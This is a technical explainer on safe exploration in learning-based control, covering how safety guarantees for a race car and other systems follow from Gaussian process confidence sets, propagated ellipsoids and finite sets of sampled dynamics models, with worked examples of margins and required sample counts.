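# Safety guarantees from a finite set of sampled dynamics models

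## The safety constraint and the set of plausible models

In learning-based control, a controller builds its model of a system from data it gathers while running that system. Where a bad action can do damage, the controller has to respect a safety constraint from the first trial on, when the model is still poor. This problem is known as safe exploration. In one recent family of methods, the controller draws a finite number of candidate models from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions, updated with data) and accepts only behaviour that stays safe, with a margin, under all of them. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) gives a guarantee that a region built from such samples contains the real system's path with a probability the user sets in advance.

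Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, carry the idea over to reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error, and try it on a remote-controlled race car. The car must reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres, and it must not crash into the tyres while it is still learning how it responds to its controls. Its state $x_t$ at step $t$ is a list of seven numbers, its action $a_t$ a list of two, and the controller picks a new action 60 times a second. A policy $\pi$ is the rule that picks the action from the state. The next state follows from

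$$x_{t+1} = f^*(x_t, a_t) + w_t .$$

Here $f^*$ is the true dynamics, a fixed function that nobody knows exactly, and $w_t$ is the process noise, a random disturbance with standard deviation $\sigma_w$ that is drawn anew at every step. More driving reduces the uncertainty about $f^*$, called epistemic uncertainty, but does not reduce the noise.

The car learns in episodes of $T$ steps. Each step has a safety cost $c(x_t,a_t)$ between 0 and some maximum $C_{\max}$; for the race car the cost is the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres. The cost return of a policy under a dynamics function $f$ is the expected total,

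$$J_c(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(x_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the starting state and the process noise. The same policy has one cost return under the real car and another under a wrong model of it. The controller tries to collect as much reward as it can subject to $J_c(\pi, f^*) \le d$, where $d$ is the budget, and safe exploration adds that every policy it runs along the way must satisfy this inequality too. Vignola and colleagues set $d = 15$ for the race car, which leaves room for minor contact with the tyres and penalises heavy collisions.

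### Two meanings of safety

A problem with a budget on expected total cost is a constrained Markov decision process, the usual formulation in reinforcement learning. Because the budget limits an average, a policy can satisfy it and still crash badly in some episodes. For example, if the race car loses 150 units of energy in a crash in one episode out of twenty and none in the other nineteen, the policy's cost return is 7.5, half the car's budget.

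Control engineers usually mean something stricter. In model predictive control, the controller plans a short trajectory at every step, carries out the first action and plans again, and the constraint applies to each state on the way. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, call a system $\delta$-safe if

$$\Pr\left[x_t \in \mathcal{X} \text{ and } a_t \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for all } t\right] \ge 1-\delta ,$$

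with $\mathcal{X}$ the allowed states and $\mathcal{U}$ the allowed actions. For a car on a motorway, $\mathcal{X}$ could be the lane and $\mathcal{U}$ the physical limits on steering and acceleration. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, work with the same kind of definition and remark that constraints in expectation tend to be less strict.

Because "for all $t$" is inside the probability, the constraint bounds the chance of a violation over the whole trajectory. Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* that many controllers bound the chance of a violation only at each step. If a car took 60 steps a second and each step were independently safe with probability 0.99, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps (under two seconds) without a violation.

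The two definitions coincide when the budget is zero. A cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is practically always zero, so a zero budget turns the constraint on the average into a constraint on every state. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) sets up a pendulum task this way, with a budget of 0 and a cost equal to the amount by which the angular speed exceeds 6. No policy can strictly meet that budget under Gaussian noise, because the noise is unbounded and always leaves a small chance of exceeding that speed. Lew and colleagues give much the same reason for tolerating a small probability of failure.

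Both kinds of guarantee hold "with high probability". For a cost budget, which already involves an expectation, this probability separately accounts for the chance that noise in past measurements misled the controller or that the random draw of models was unlucky. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the data and the draw of models, $J_c(\pi_n, f^*) \le d$ holds for the policies $\pi_n$ of all episodes $n$ at once. If the unlucky event occurs, the guarantee lapses for the whole run, so a failure probability of 0.05 does not mean that one episode in twenty is unsafe. Koller and colleagues consider a system with noisy measurements but no process noise, so their probability concerns the data alone.

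### Gaussian process regression

The controller needs to know which dynamics functions its data still leave open. Write $z = (x,a)$ for a state and action together. A Gaussian process starts from a prior mean $\mu(z)$, for instance the prediction of a simulator, and a kernel $k(z,z')$, which sets how strongly the values of the function at two inputs correlate. The controller fits one process to each coordinate of the state. After it has observed some transitions, with inputs $Z$ and next-state values $y$, the updated mean and variance at any input are

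$$\mu_n(z) = \mu(z) + k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\,(y - \mu(Z)),$$

$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^\top (K_n + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\, k_n(z).$$

The vector $k_n(z)$ holds the kernel values between $z$ and the observed inputs, and the matrix $K_n$ holds the kernel values between each pair of observed inputs. The term $y - \mu(Z)$ is the difference between the observed outputs and the prior mean's predictions.

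As an example, suppose $k(z,z)=1$ everywhere, the noise variance is 0.25, and the only observation is 1 above the prior prediction. At the observed input, the mean rises by $1/1.25 = 0.8$ and the variance falls from 1 to 0.2. At an input whose kernel value with the observed input is 0.5, the mean rises by 0.4 and the variance falls only to 0.8. At an input with kernel value 0, neither changes. The standard deviation $\sigma_n$ measures only epistemic uncertainty, and it depends on where the car has driven but not on the values observed there.

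### The norm bound and the confidence set

That last property is also a weakness. The formula would give the same $\sigma_n$ for a car that behaves erratically between data points as for a well-behaved one, so we can't prove anything about a fixed function $f^*$ from $\sigma_n$ alone. Koller and colleagues note that reliable error estimates are impossible for arbitrary functions, so some assumption has to exclude the erratic ones.

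The standard assumption is that the gap $g = f^* - \mu$ belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) and that its norm there is at most a known number $B$. The RKHS is a space of functions built from weighted sums of kernel functions, $g(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(z, z_i)$, with squared norm $\|g\|_k^2 = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(z_i,z_j)$. The norm grows with the size of the function and with how quickly it changes between inputs that the kernel treats as similar. Suppose two inputs have a kernel value of 0.9 between them, and again $k(z,z)=1$. A function equal to $1$ at both can have a norm as low as 1.03, but a function equal to $1$ at one and $-1$ at the other has a norm of at least about 4.5, so a bound of $B = 2$ rules it out.

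In practice, $B$ bounds the mismatch between the prior model and the real system. The user must supply its value, which is hard to justify. Even before any data arrive, $B$ implies that $|g(z)| \le B\sqrt{k(z,z)}$ at every input $z$, so the true dynamics lie in a band around the prior mean.

Data narrow the band. Vignola and colleagues take the width from a 2017 theorem by Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Aditya Gopalan, adapted to a state with $d_x$ coordinates. With the scaling factor

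$$\beta_n(\delta) = B + \sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{nT} + 1 + \ln(d_x/\delta)\right)},$$

the true dynamics satisfy $|\mu_{n,j}(z) - f^*_j(z)| \le \beta_n(\delta)\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)$ for every input $z$, every coordinate $j$ and every episode $n$, all with a joint probability of at least $1-\delta$. The quantity $\gamma_{nT}$ is the maximum information gain, a measure of how much $nT$ observations could possibly reveal about a function under this kernel: the largest value of $\tfrac12 \log\det(I + \sigma_w^{-2}K)$ over all choices of $nT$ inputs. For common kernels such as the squared exponential it grows very slowly with the amount of data. Koller and colleagues use a close variant, $B + 4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}$, with the noise level $\lambda$ as an explicit multiplier.

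The confidence set $\mathcal{F}_n$ consists of all dynamics functions that stay inside these bounds:

$$\mathcal{F}_n = \left\{ f : |\mu_{n,j}(z) - f_j(z)| \le \beta_n(\delta)\,\sigma_{n,j}(z) \text{ for all } j, z \right\}.$$

With the illustrative values $B=1$, $d_x=7$, $\delta=0.05$ and an information gain of 20, $\beta_n$ is about 8.2, so the confidence band extends more than eight standard deviations to each side, compared with two for an ordinary 95 per cent interval. Lew and colleagues consider such bounds generally too conservative and note that experimenters choose the scaling constant by rule of thumb instead.

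### The worst-case problem

Given the confidence set, the safety condition on a policy fits on one line:

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d .$$

This suffices when $f^*$ is in $\mathcal{F}_n$, because the policy's cost return under $f^*$ then cannot exceed the maximum over $\mathcal{F}_n$. Before it has any data, the controller also needs one policy that passes this test with some slack, because otherwise it cannot run the first episode safely.

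The maximum is hard to compute. Each function in $\mathcal{F}_n$ has a value at infinitely many inputs. Even a grid with ten points for each of the seven state coordinates and two action coordinates has a billion inputs, and $f$ has seven outputs at each. The objective is also non-convex, since $f$ is applied repeatedly to its own output ($x_2$ is already $f$ applied to a value of $f$), and a search can stop at a local maximum. This error is dangerous because a local maximum lies below the true one, so a controller that relies on it will accept policies that break the budget. Finally, this search is nested inside the search over policies, because each candidate policy has its own worst-case dynamics.

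Even an exact solution would be more conservative than the assumptions require. The definition of $\mathcal{F}_n$ contains no smoothness condition, so the worst case includes functions that jump from the top of the band to the bottom between neighbouring states, even though the norm bound $B$ excludes them.

Researchers have long used approximations instead. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* lists linearisation of the dynamics and moment matching, which replaces the distribution of the next state with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. Koller and colleagues concede that approximate propagation often works well in practice, but it does not prove that the real system is safe.

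### Propagating ellipsoids

Koller and colleagues keep the proof but do not search over functions. Their controller instead follows a set of states forward in time. It splits the dynamics into a known prior model $h$ and an unknown error $g$, and models $g$ with a Gaussian process with mean $\mu_n$. Suppose the current state lies in an ellipsoid $R$ with centre $p$, and the plan prescribes action $a$.

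1. The controller linearises $h$ around $p$ and maps $R$ through the linear model. The result is a new ellipsoid with centre $h(p,a) + \mu_n(p,a)$.
2. It bounds everything that the linear picture leaves out, coordinate by coordinate, by $\beta_n\sigma_n(p,a) + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla h}\, l^2 + L_g\, l$. Here $l$ is the largest distance from $p$ to the edge of $R$, and the constants $L_{\nabla h}$ and $L_g$ limit how fast the slope of $h$ and the value of $g$ can change.
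3. It wraps the resulting box of errors in an ellipsoid, adds that to the ellipsoid from step 1, and encloses the sum in one more ellipsoid, which becomes the $R$ of the next step.

The true next state lies in the new ellipsoid with probability at least $1-\delta$, for any $R$ and $a$. The controller's plans must end in a region where a backup controller can keep the system safe, so that the system can always return to safety.

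Every enclosure adds slack, and the slack compounds. A larger ellipsoid gives a larger $l$, which increases the error bound and makes the next ellipsoid larger still. The term $L_g\,l$ remains even where the Gaussian process has no uncertainty at the centre. Wabersich and Zeilinger review a group of learning-based predictive controllers that includes this one, and they list over-cautious predictions from constants of this type among the group's typical faults.

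Even if all the enclosures were tight, a further loss would remain, because the ellipsoid records where the car may be but not which dynamics function would have brought it there. The model error can therefore take any value in its range again at the next step, although the true function is fixed. An example is the toy system $x_{t+1} = -x_t + \theta$, which starts at 0 and has an unknown constant $\theta$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. For any fixed $\theta$, the state alternates between $\theta$ and 0, so it stays between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. If $\theta$ may change at each step, the worst case is $0.1$, then $-0.2$, then $0.3$, and after 50 steps the set of possible states reaches 5. A controller that plans with this set will rule out behaviour that is safe for every possible fixed $\theta$.

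The opposite shortcut treats the errors at successive steps as independent random noise, which can underestimate the total error. If a system drifts by the same unknown amount at each step, the error after 100 steps is 100 times the one-step error. Independent errors partly cancel, so they typically add up to only about 10 times the one-step error. For this reason, Lew and colleagues insist that a guarantee must account for the correlation that a fixed unknown creates between errors along a trajectory. Koller and colleagues explicitly avoid assuming independence, so their sets err only towards caution.

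### Penalties on uncertainty

ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, keeps the cost budget and the worst-case problem. In its ideal form it maintains a set of policies certified as safe. For each policy $\pi'$ in the set, it computes a pessimistic cost, which is the largest cost return over all models that lie in every confidence set so far. It adds a new policy $\pi$ if, for some $\pi'$ in the set, the pessimistic cost plus a bound on how much the cost return can change when the actions of $\pi'$ are replaced by those of $\pi$ is at most $d$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics are among the remaining models. In that case the pessimistic cost is never below the true cost return, and by induction from an initial set of safe policies, every episode stays within the budget.

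The proof assumes that the maximum over models can be computed, but As and colleagues call the algorithm difficult to implement when states and actions are continuous. For control from camera images, they therefore drop the maximum and add a term $\lambda\|\sigma_n(x_t,a_t)\|$ to the cost of every step, which penalises policies for entering regions where the model is uncertain. A large enough $\lambda$ makes the penalised cost an upper bound on the true one. In the Gaussian process setting, an inequality from Vignola and colleagues implies that $\lambda = C_{\max} T \beta_n / \sigma_w$ suffices if the controller plans with the posterior mean. With 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, as in ActSafe's simulated robot tasks, and an assumed largest step cost of 1, noise of 0.1 and $\beta_n = 8$, this $\lambda$ is 80,000. Even a policy with no predicted cost would then pass only if its standard deviations,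 summed over the episode, stayed below about 0.0003, which hardly any policy would achieve. As and colleagues treat $\lambda$ as a hyperparameter to be tuned by experiment, and the guarantee does not cover a tuned value.

Their Gaussian process experiments use a different heuristic. The planner simulates several trajectories for each candidate action sequence and takes the largest cost as the worst case. At each step, it draws a new next state from the Gaussian process's prediction at that point, with spread $\sigma_n$ and without the factor $\beta_n$ that the proof needs. No such trajectory follows a single dynamics function, whereas the newer methods draw whole functions and hold each one fixed throughout the simulation.

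## Why one sampled model near the truth is enough

The methods that draw whole functions replace the maximum over the confidence set $\mathcal{F}_n$ with a maximum over $M$ sampled models $f^1, \dots, f^M$. A finite sample will almost never contain the worst model in the set, and it doesn't have to. The argument needs only one sampled model that is close to the true dynamics everywhere, so that for some $m$

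$$|f^m_j(z) - f^*_j(z)| \le \zeta \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ and every coordinate } j .$$

The tolerance $\zeta$ sets how close a sampled model must be to $f^*$. Each draw from the Gaussian process has a small chance of being that close, so with enough draws at least one very probably is. The posterior mean is a better single guess than a random draw, but there is no comparable assurance that it is close to $f^*$, because its error can be as large as $\beta_n\sigma_n$ where data are scarce.

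Nobody can tell which sample is the close one, since that would require knowing $f^*$. The controller therefore imposes the same constraint on all of them. Vignola and colleagues accept a policy $\pi$ only if

$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \quad \text{for all } m = 1, \dots, M .$$

The safety margin $\Delta_\zeta$ is an upper bound on how much the cost return of a policy can differ between the true dynamics and a model within $\zeta$ of them. If sample $m$ is the close one, then

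$$J_c(\pi, f^*) \le J_c(\pi, f^m) + \Delta_\zeta \le (d - \Delta_\zeta) + \Delta_\zeta = d .$$

Suppose the budget is 15, the margin is 1, and a policy has cost returns of 3, 9, 13.5, 6 and 11 under five samples. All five are below 14, so the policy passes, and its true cost return is at most 14.5 whichever sample is close to the truth. If one sample had given 14.2, the controller would have rejected the policy, even if that sample was nothing like the real car. Samples far from the truth can therefore reduce performance by ruling out safe policies, but they can't make the controller accept an unsafe one.

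To test a policy, the controller simulates it under $M$ known models and compares the $M$ resulting numbers with a threshold, so it no longer has to search over functions. The remaining step is to find a value for the margin.

### The margin for expected cost

A small model error can grow over an episode, because each step starts where the previous one ended. To bound the total effect, Vignola and colleagues replace one model with the other one step at a time. For a fixed policy, they consider an episode that follows the true dynamics $f^*$ for the first $t$ steps and the close sample $f'$ for the rest. The whole episode follows $f'$ when $t=0$ and $f^*$ when $t=T$. Raising $t$ by one changes the dynamics at a single step, so the gap between the cost returns under the two models is a sum of $T$ one-step gaps.

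In each one-step gap, both versions of the episode are in the same state $x$ and take the same action $a$. The next state is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_w$ in every coordinate, centred at $f^*(x,a)$ in one version and $f'(x,a)$ in the other. After this step both versions follow $f'$, so the expected remaining cost is the same function $V$ of the next state in both, with values between 0 and $T C_{\max}$. If the two Gaussians nearly coincide, the average of $V$ is nearly the same under both, whatever shape $V$ has.

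Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, supply the inequality that makes this precise. They needed it to bound how much extra cost a learning controller incurs because it does not know the dynamics in advance. Applied here, it limits the one-step gap to

$$T C_{\max} \cdot \min\left\{ \frac{\|f^*(x,a) - f'(x,a)\|}{\sigma_w},\; 1 \right\}.$$

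Each of the $d_x$ coordinates differs by at most $\zeta$, so the distance in the numerator is at most $\zeta\sqrt{d_x}$. Adding up the $T$ steps gives

$$\Delta_\zeta = \zeta \sqrt{d_x}\, \frac{T^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w} .$$

The horizon $T$ is squared because the models can diverge at any of the $T$ steps, and each divergence can affect the cost of up to $T$ steps.

Suppose a system has four state coordinates, episodes of 50 steps, a largest step cost of 1 and noise of 0.1. Even a tolerance of $\zeta = 0.001$, a hundredth of the noise, gives a margin of $0.001 \cdot 2 \cdot 2500 / 0.1 = 50$, which is the largest cost an episode can have. For any budget below 50, the tightened constraint would require a negative cost, so no policy could satisfy it.

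A usable margin has to leave room for at least the policy that the controller knows to be safe at the start. Vignola and colleagues assume that this policy stays below the budget by some slack $\Delta$ under every model in the initial band around the prior mean. They clip all samples to that band, so the policy passes the tightened test whenever $\Delta_\zeta < \Delta$, and the controller always has something safe to run. This turns into a limit on the tolerance:

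$$\zeta < \frac{\sigma_w \Delta}{\sqrt{d_x}\, T^2 C_{\max}} .$$

With a slack of 1, the example requires $\zeta < 0.00002$, so one of the sampled models would have to match the true dynamics to within 1/5000 of the noise level at every state and action.

### How loose the bound is

A margin of 50 may be larger than any cost difference the two models could actually have. The simulation lemma is the standard result on how far a policy's return can shift when the model is slightly wrong. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) show that the usual proof counts a new portion of mismatched probability at every step, so the total soon exceeds 1.

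Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the two models' state distributions. If the models' next-state distributions share at least a fraction $1-p$ of their probability from every state, then after $t$ steps the state distributions still share at least $(1-p)^t$, which approaches zero but never becomes negative. The expected costs at step $t$ therefore differ by at most $C_{\max}\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)$. Lobel and Parr use sums over discrete states, but the same argument holds with integrals over continuous ones.

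In the example, the two Gaussians have a standard deviation of 0.1 and centres at most 0.002 apart, so $p$ is about 0.008. After 50 steps, the distributions still share at least 67 per cent of their probability. Summing the differences over the episode gives a margin of 8.6 instead of 50.

Most of that improvement comes from correcting two simple overestimates rather than from the compounding. The derivation above bounds the remaining cost at every step by the full $T C_{\max}$, even though the remaining episode gets shorter, and this roughly doubles the margin. It also uses 2 per cent for the mismatch between the two Gaussians, when the exact figure is 0.8 per cent. Correcting these two overestimates alone reduces the margin from 50 to about 10.

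The sharper bound also helps less than it appears to when choosing $\zeta$. Getting the margin down to 1 still requires a tolerance of about 0.0001, five times the earlier figure. Lobel and Parr prove that their bound can't be improved in general by constructing two models that reach it. In one model, the system stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to a state that gives no reward. A car that gets stuck against the tyres would behave in much the same way, with costs in place of rewards.

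However, many controlled systems recover from small errors. Suppose the policy's steering corrections halve any deviation at each step, and the step cost changes by at most 1 when the state changes by 1. If we run the true system and the close sample with identical noise, their states never get more than 0.004 apart, so their total costs over 50 steps differ by at most 0.2. The margin formula does not account for this stability.

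In practice the margin is smaller than the proof requires. Vignola and colleagues ran their Gaussian process experiments with 30 samples and report that smaller tightenings than ActSafe needs were enough to keep the system safe. They observed this in two simulated tasks, and the theorem does not cover margins chosen this way.

### Why less noise makes the margin larger

The noise level $\sigma_w$ is in the denominator of $\Delta_\zeta$, so a machine with less noise needs a larger margin. If the noise in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the margin at the same tolerance rises from 50 to 500, and a slack of 1 requires $\zeta < 0.000002$.

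Noise is needed because the proof assumes only that the remaining cost $V$ lies between 0 and $T C_{\max}$, so $V$ can jump. Suppose the race car clears a tyre by 1 millimetre under the sampled model, but its path runs 2 millimetres closer under the true dynamics. Without noise, the car always misses the tyre in simulation and always hits it in reality. With noise of 10 centimetres, it hits the tyre in 49.6 per cent of simulated runs and 50.4 per cent of real ones. The simulated cost is now close to the real cost, although the driving is much less precise.

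The margin shrinks only because noise blurs the boundary between a hit and a miss, so two slightly different models give nearly the same average cost return. A smaller margin does not mean that a noisier system is safer. In the example, noise raises the share of simulated runs that end in a collision from zero to almost half, and these collisions count toward the cost return that the controller checks.

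Vignola and colleagues mention that, instead of assuming Gaussian noise, one can assume that the costs, rewards, true dynamics and policies are Lipschitz continuous, which means that their outputs change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in their inputs. This rules out a jump like the one at the tyre. But it also introduces an amplification that grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and they chose Gaussian noise to avoid that.

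### The margin for state constraints

Model predictive control requires every state on the way to be allowed, so a bound on the average cost is no help. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* takes the Lipschitz route and bounds the distance between the real path and the path of the close sample. It splits the dynamics into a known part $h$ and an unknown part $g^*$:

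$$x_{k+1} = h(x_k,u_k) + B_d\left(g^*(x_k,u_k) + w_k\right).$$

Control engineers call the action the input, $u_k$. The matrix $B_d$ determines which coordinates of the state the unknown part can affect. For a pendulum, the state is an angle and an angular speed, and gravity changes the speed by an unknown amount. The angle follows from the speed, so $B_d$ is the column $(0,1)^\top$ and its norm is 1. The samples are now models $g^m$ of the unknown part alone, and one of them is within $\zeta$ of $g^*$.

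The theorem also assumes that the noise never exceeds a known bound $\bar w$ and that the true dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant $L$ with respect to the state. The second assumption means that if two copies of the real system start a distance $e$ apart and receive the same input, they are at most $Le$ apart one step later.

Let $e_k$ be the distance between the real state and the state of the close sample after $k$ steps under the same inputs. Both start from the same state, so $e_0 = 0$. Over the next step, the existing distance grows by at most a factor $L$. The model error adds at most $\|B_d\|\zeta$, and the noise, which the sampled trajectory leaves out, adds at most $\|B_d\|\bar w$. Therefore

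$$e_{k+1} \le L e_k + \|B_d\|(\zeta + \bar w),$$

and applying this repeatedly gives the radius

$$r_k = \|B_d\|(\zeta + \bar w)\left(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}\right).$$

The controller simulates all $M$ samples, draws a ball of radius $r_k$ around each simulated state at step $k$, and takes the union of the balls as its reachable set. By the theorem, the real state lies in this set at every step up to $k$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. To use the set as a constraint, the controller accepts a sequence of inputs only if each simulated state lies inside the allowed region by at least $r_k$. As with the cost budget, the controller has to keep all the trajectories clear of the boundary, even though the real path is near only one of them.

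Whether the result is useful depends on the sum of powers of $L$. At step 20 this sum is 57 for $L=1.1$ and about 6,650 for $L=1.5$. With $\|B_d\|=1$ and $\zeta+\bar w = 0.002$, the radius is 0.11 for $L=1.1$ and 13.3 for $L=1.5$. If the state were a car's position in metres, the smaller radius would fit within a motorway lane and the larger one would cover the whole carriageway. For $L=1$ the radius grows linearly with $k$, and for $L$ below 1 it levels off.

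Engineers can often lower $L$ without changing the system. One way is to plan with feedback, replacing the fixed input at each step with a rule $u = Kx + v$ that corrects deviations as they arise. Another is to measure distance differently. Suppose that at each step $x_1$ becomes $0.9x_1 + x_2$ and $x_2$ becomes $0.9x_2$. Any deviation eventually dies out, but $L$ is 1.53 in ordinary distance because a deviation in $x_2$ adds to $x_1$ before it fades. In a norm that weights $x_2$ ten times as heavily, $L$ is 0.95. Errors in $x_2$ also count tenfold in this norm, but the 20-step multiplier still falls from about 9,300 to at most 130.

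With both feedback and a weighted norm, *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability* obtains $L = 1.0016$ for a simulated car and 0.96 for a pendulum. The sum at step 20 is then about 20 for the car and 14 for the pendulum.

This recursion is of the same kind as the one that made the ellipsoids of Koller and colleagues grow, and it has the same weakness when $L$ exceeds 1. But the ellipsoids carry the whole uncertainty of the Gaussian process from step to step, while the balls carry only the leftover $\zeta$ and the noise. In the toy system $x_{t+1} = -x_t + \theta$, with $\theta$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, step-by-step propagation produced a set that reached 5 after 50 steps. Every sampled trajectory is back at 0 after 50 steps, and if one of the sampled values of $\theta$ is within 0.01 of the true one, the balls around the trajectories have radius 0.5. The resulting set is still larger than it needs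 to be, but ten times smaller than before.

The same contrast appears in a more realistic task, a simulated car making an evasive lane change of 51 steps. The ellipsoids became extremely conservative within 14 steps and then too large to compute. With enough samples, the sampled set stayed within the track for the entire manoeuvre. This comparison favours sampling, since the noise bound was only one millionth and the training data had no noise. More samples can reduce $\zeta$ but not $\bar w$, so on a noisier system the balls would keep a minimum size however many samples were drawn.

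Noise therefore shrinks the margin for expected cost and enlarges the margin for state constraints. As stated, the two theorems don't apply to the same system, because one assumes Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, and the other assumes bounded noise. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability* cites recent work on stochastic reachability as a way to relax the bounded-noise assumption.

### One draw covers every policy

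Under the safety theorem of Vignola and colleagues, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, in every episode, any policy that meets the tightened constraint on all $M$ samples has a true cost return of at most $d$, whether or not the controller runs it. The $2\delta$ allows $\delta$ for the chance that no sample is close to $f^*$ and $\delta$ for the chance that the Gaussian process error bounds fail. Those bounds matter because the algorithm clips its samples to them as data arrive. Neither this theorem nor the one for reachable sets requires $f^*$ to be a random draw from the Gaussian process, which the scenario approach, an older sampling method, would require.

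The theorem also covers policies devised after the controller draws the samples. Whether a close sample exists depends on $f^*$ and the draw, not on the policy. If one exists, it is close to $f^*$ at every state and action that any policy could reach, so the margin holds for all policies at once.

Chance affects the guarantee only when the models are sampled, so the controller can then try a million policies against the same samples without increasing the failure probability. An ordinary statistical test that used a separate batch of simulations for each policy would not give this protection. If an unsafe policy had a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck, about ten of 1,000 unsafe candidates would pass. An optimiser might well choose one of those ten, because it looks for high reward and cutting close to the tyres is often the fastest route to the goal.

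This is also why the closeness has to be uniform. For a single policy fixed in advance, deriving the cost margin requires only the average gap between the models over the states the policy visits. But if the close sample were accurate on 99 per cent of inputs and badly wrong on the rest, an optimiser could find a policy with a low predicted cost because it visits the inputs where the model is wrong.

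The safety guarantee does not require a thorough search for a good policy. If the search stops early, the policy it returns earns less reward but is still safe, provided that it meets all $M$ constraints. The same holds if the controller predicts its reward with a poor model or chooses a policy to gather data. In the worst-case problem over $\mathcal{F}_n$, by contrast, a search for the worst model that stopped at a local maximum could make an unsafe policy look safe.

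The theorem assumes that the cost return $J_c(\pi, f^m)$, an expectation over the process noise, is known exactly, but a program estimates it from a finite number of simulated episodes. The estimation errors depend on the policy, so an optimiser can exploit them. The reachable-set computation avoids this problem because it simulates each sampled model without noise and accounts for the noise in the radius.

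### Plausible models that the samples miss

The sampled constraint gives a weaker guarantee than the worst-case constraint, which protects against every model in the confidence set. Suppose the car actually pulls slightly to the left, but the data don't rule out that it pulls to the right. If one sampled model matches the true car and none pulls strongly to the right, the controller may accept a policy that passes close to a tyre on the right. The real car is safe under this policy, but a car that pulled to the right would crash.

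The guarantee thus applies to each plausible model separately: for any given one, the draw probably contains a close sample. This is weaker than guaranteeing that the draw probably contains close samples for all plausible models at once. If there are 100 plausible models, all far apart, and a draw has a 95 per cent chance of coming close to any given one, it will miss five on average. But the true dynamics are a single function, so the chance that the draw misses them is still only 5 per cent.

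One sampled model near the truth is enough for a controller that has to run one fixed system, because that system never follows the models the sample misses. This is also one reason sampling can permit more policies than the worst-case constraint does. With a small margin, the controller can accept policies that would fail only under models that are neither true nor in the sample.

The weaker guarantee matters if the system changes. Worn tyres, for example, might give the car different dynamics that were also in the confidence set from the start. A policy that had passed the full worst-case test would still stay within its budget, but passing only the sampled test would not guarantee this, because there may be no sample close to the new dynamics.

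## How many models must be drawn

The safety argument requires one sample within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics, so $M$ must be large enough that such a sample very probably exists. The required $M$ follows from the chance that a single draw lands that close, which is easiest to calculate when the unknown is a number instead of a function.

### One unknown number

Suppose the controller knows everything about the car except its tyre grip. The posterior for the grip is normal, and the true value lies 2 standard deviations above the posterior mean. A draw is within 0.2 standard deviations of the true value if it falls between 1.8 and 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, which has probability 0.022. The chance that $M$ independent draws all miss is $(1-0.022)^M$, which drops below 5 per cent at $M=135$.

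If five independent unknowns each lie 2 standard deviations from their means, a single draw has to get all five right. The probability of that is $0.022^5$, or about 5 in a billion, so it takes about 580 million draws to be 95 per cent confident that at least one of them does.

Many of these draws are needed because the true parameter values are far from their means. If all five were exactly at their means, about 30,000 draws would be enough. Halving the tolerance doubles the number of draws for one parameter and multiplies it by 32 for five. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent multiplies the number by only 2.3.

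### The chance of landing near a function

A function has a value at every input, so a draw has to be right at infinitely many places. This is possible because the kernel correlates the values, and a draw that is close at one input is likely to be close at its neighbours as well. For a zero-mean draw $g$ from the Gaussian process, the small-ball probability is

$$\Pr\left[\,|g(z)| < \zeta \text{ for every input } z\,\right] = e^{-\phi(\zeta)} ,$$

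and $\phi(\zeta)$ is called the small-ball exponent. If 5 per cent of all draws stay within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere, $\phi(\zeta)$ is 3.

This is the chance of landing near the prior mean. The controller needs the chance of landing near the true dynamics, which differ from the prior mean by an unknown function $h$ with norm at most $B$. The shift inequality connects the two:

$$\Pr\left[\,|g(z)-h(z)| < \zeta \text{ for every } z\,\right] \;\ge\; e^{-\frac12\|h\|_k^2}\, e^{-\phi(\zeta)} .$$

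Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008) give a short proof in *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors* and trace the result to earlier work. For a single number, the proof uses the fact that the standard normal density at $h+u$ equals the density at $u$ multiplied by $e^{-h^2/2}e^{-hu}$. An interval centred on zero contains both $u$ and $-u$, and the average of $e^{-hu}$ and $e^{hu}$ is at least 1. So shifting the interval by $h$ multiplies its probability by at least $e^{-h^2/2}$. In the tyre-grip example, the probability of landing within 0.2 of the mean is 0.1585, and multiplying by $e^{-2}$ gives 0.0215, just under the exact 0.0220.

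The May 2025 preprint of *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability* prints this inequality with $\|h\|_k$ instead of $\|h\|_k^2$, although its proof uses the square. Without the square, the inequality is false for norms above 1. In the example, it would give a lower bound of 0.058 on the probability, more than twice the true value. For a norm of 3, a user who copied the misprint would draw only one-twentieth of the samples needed.

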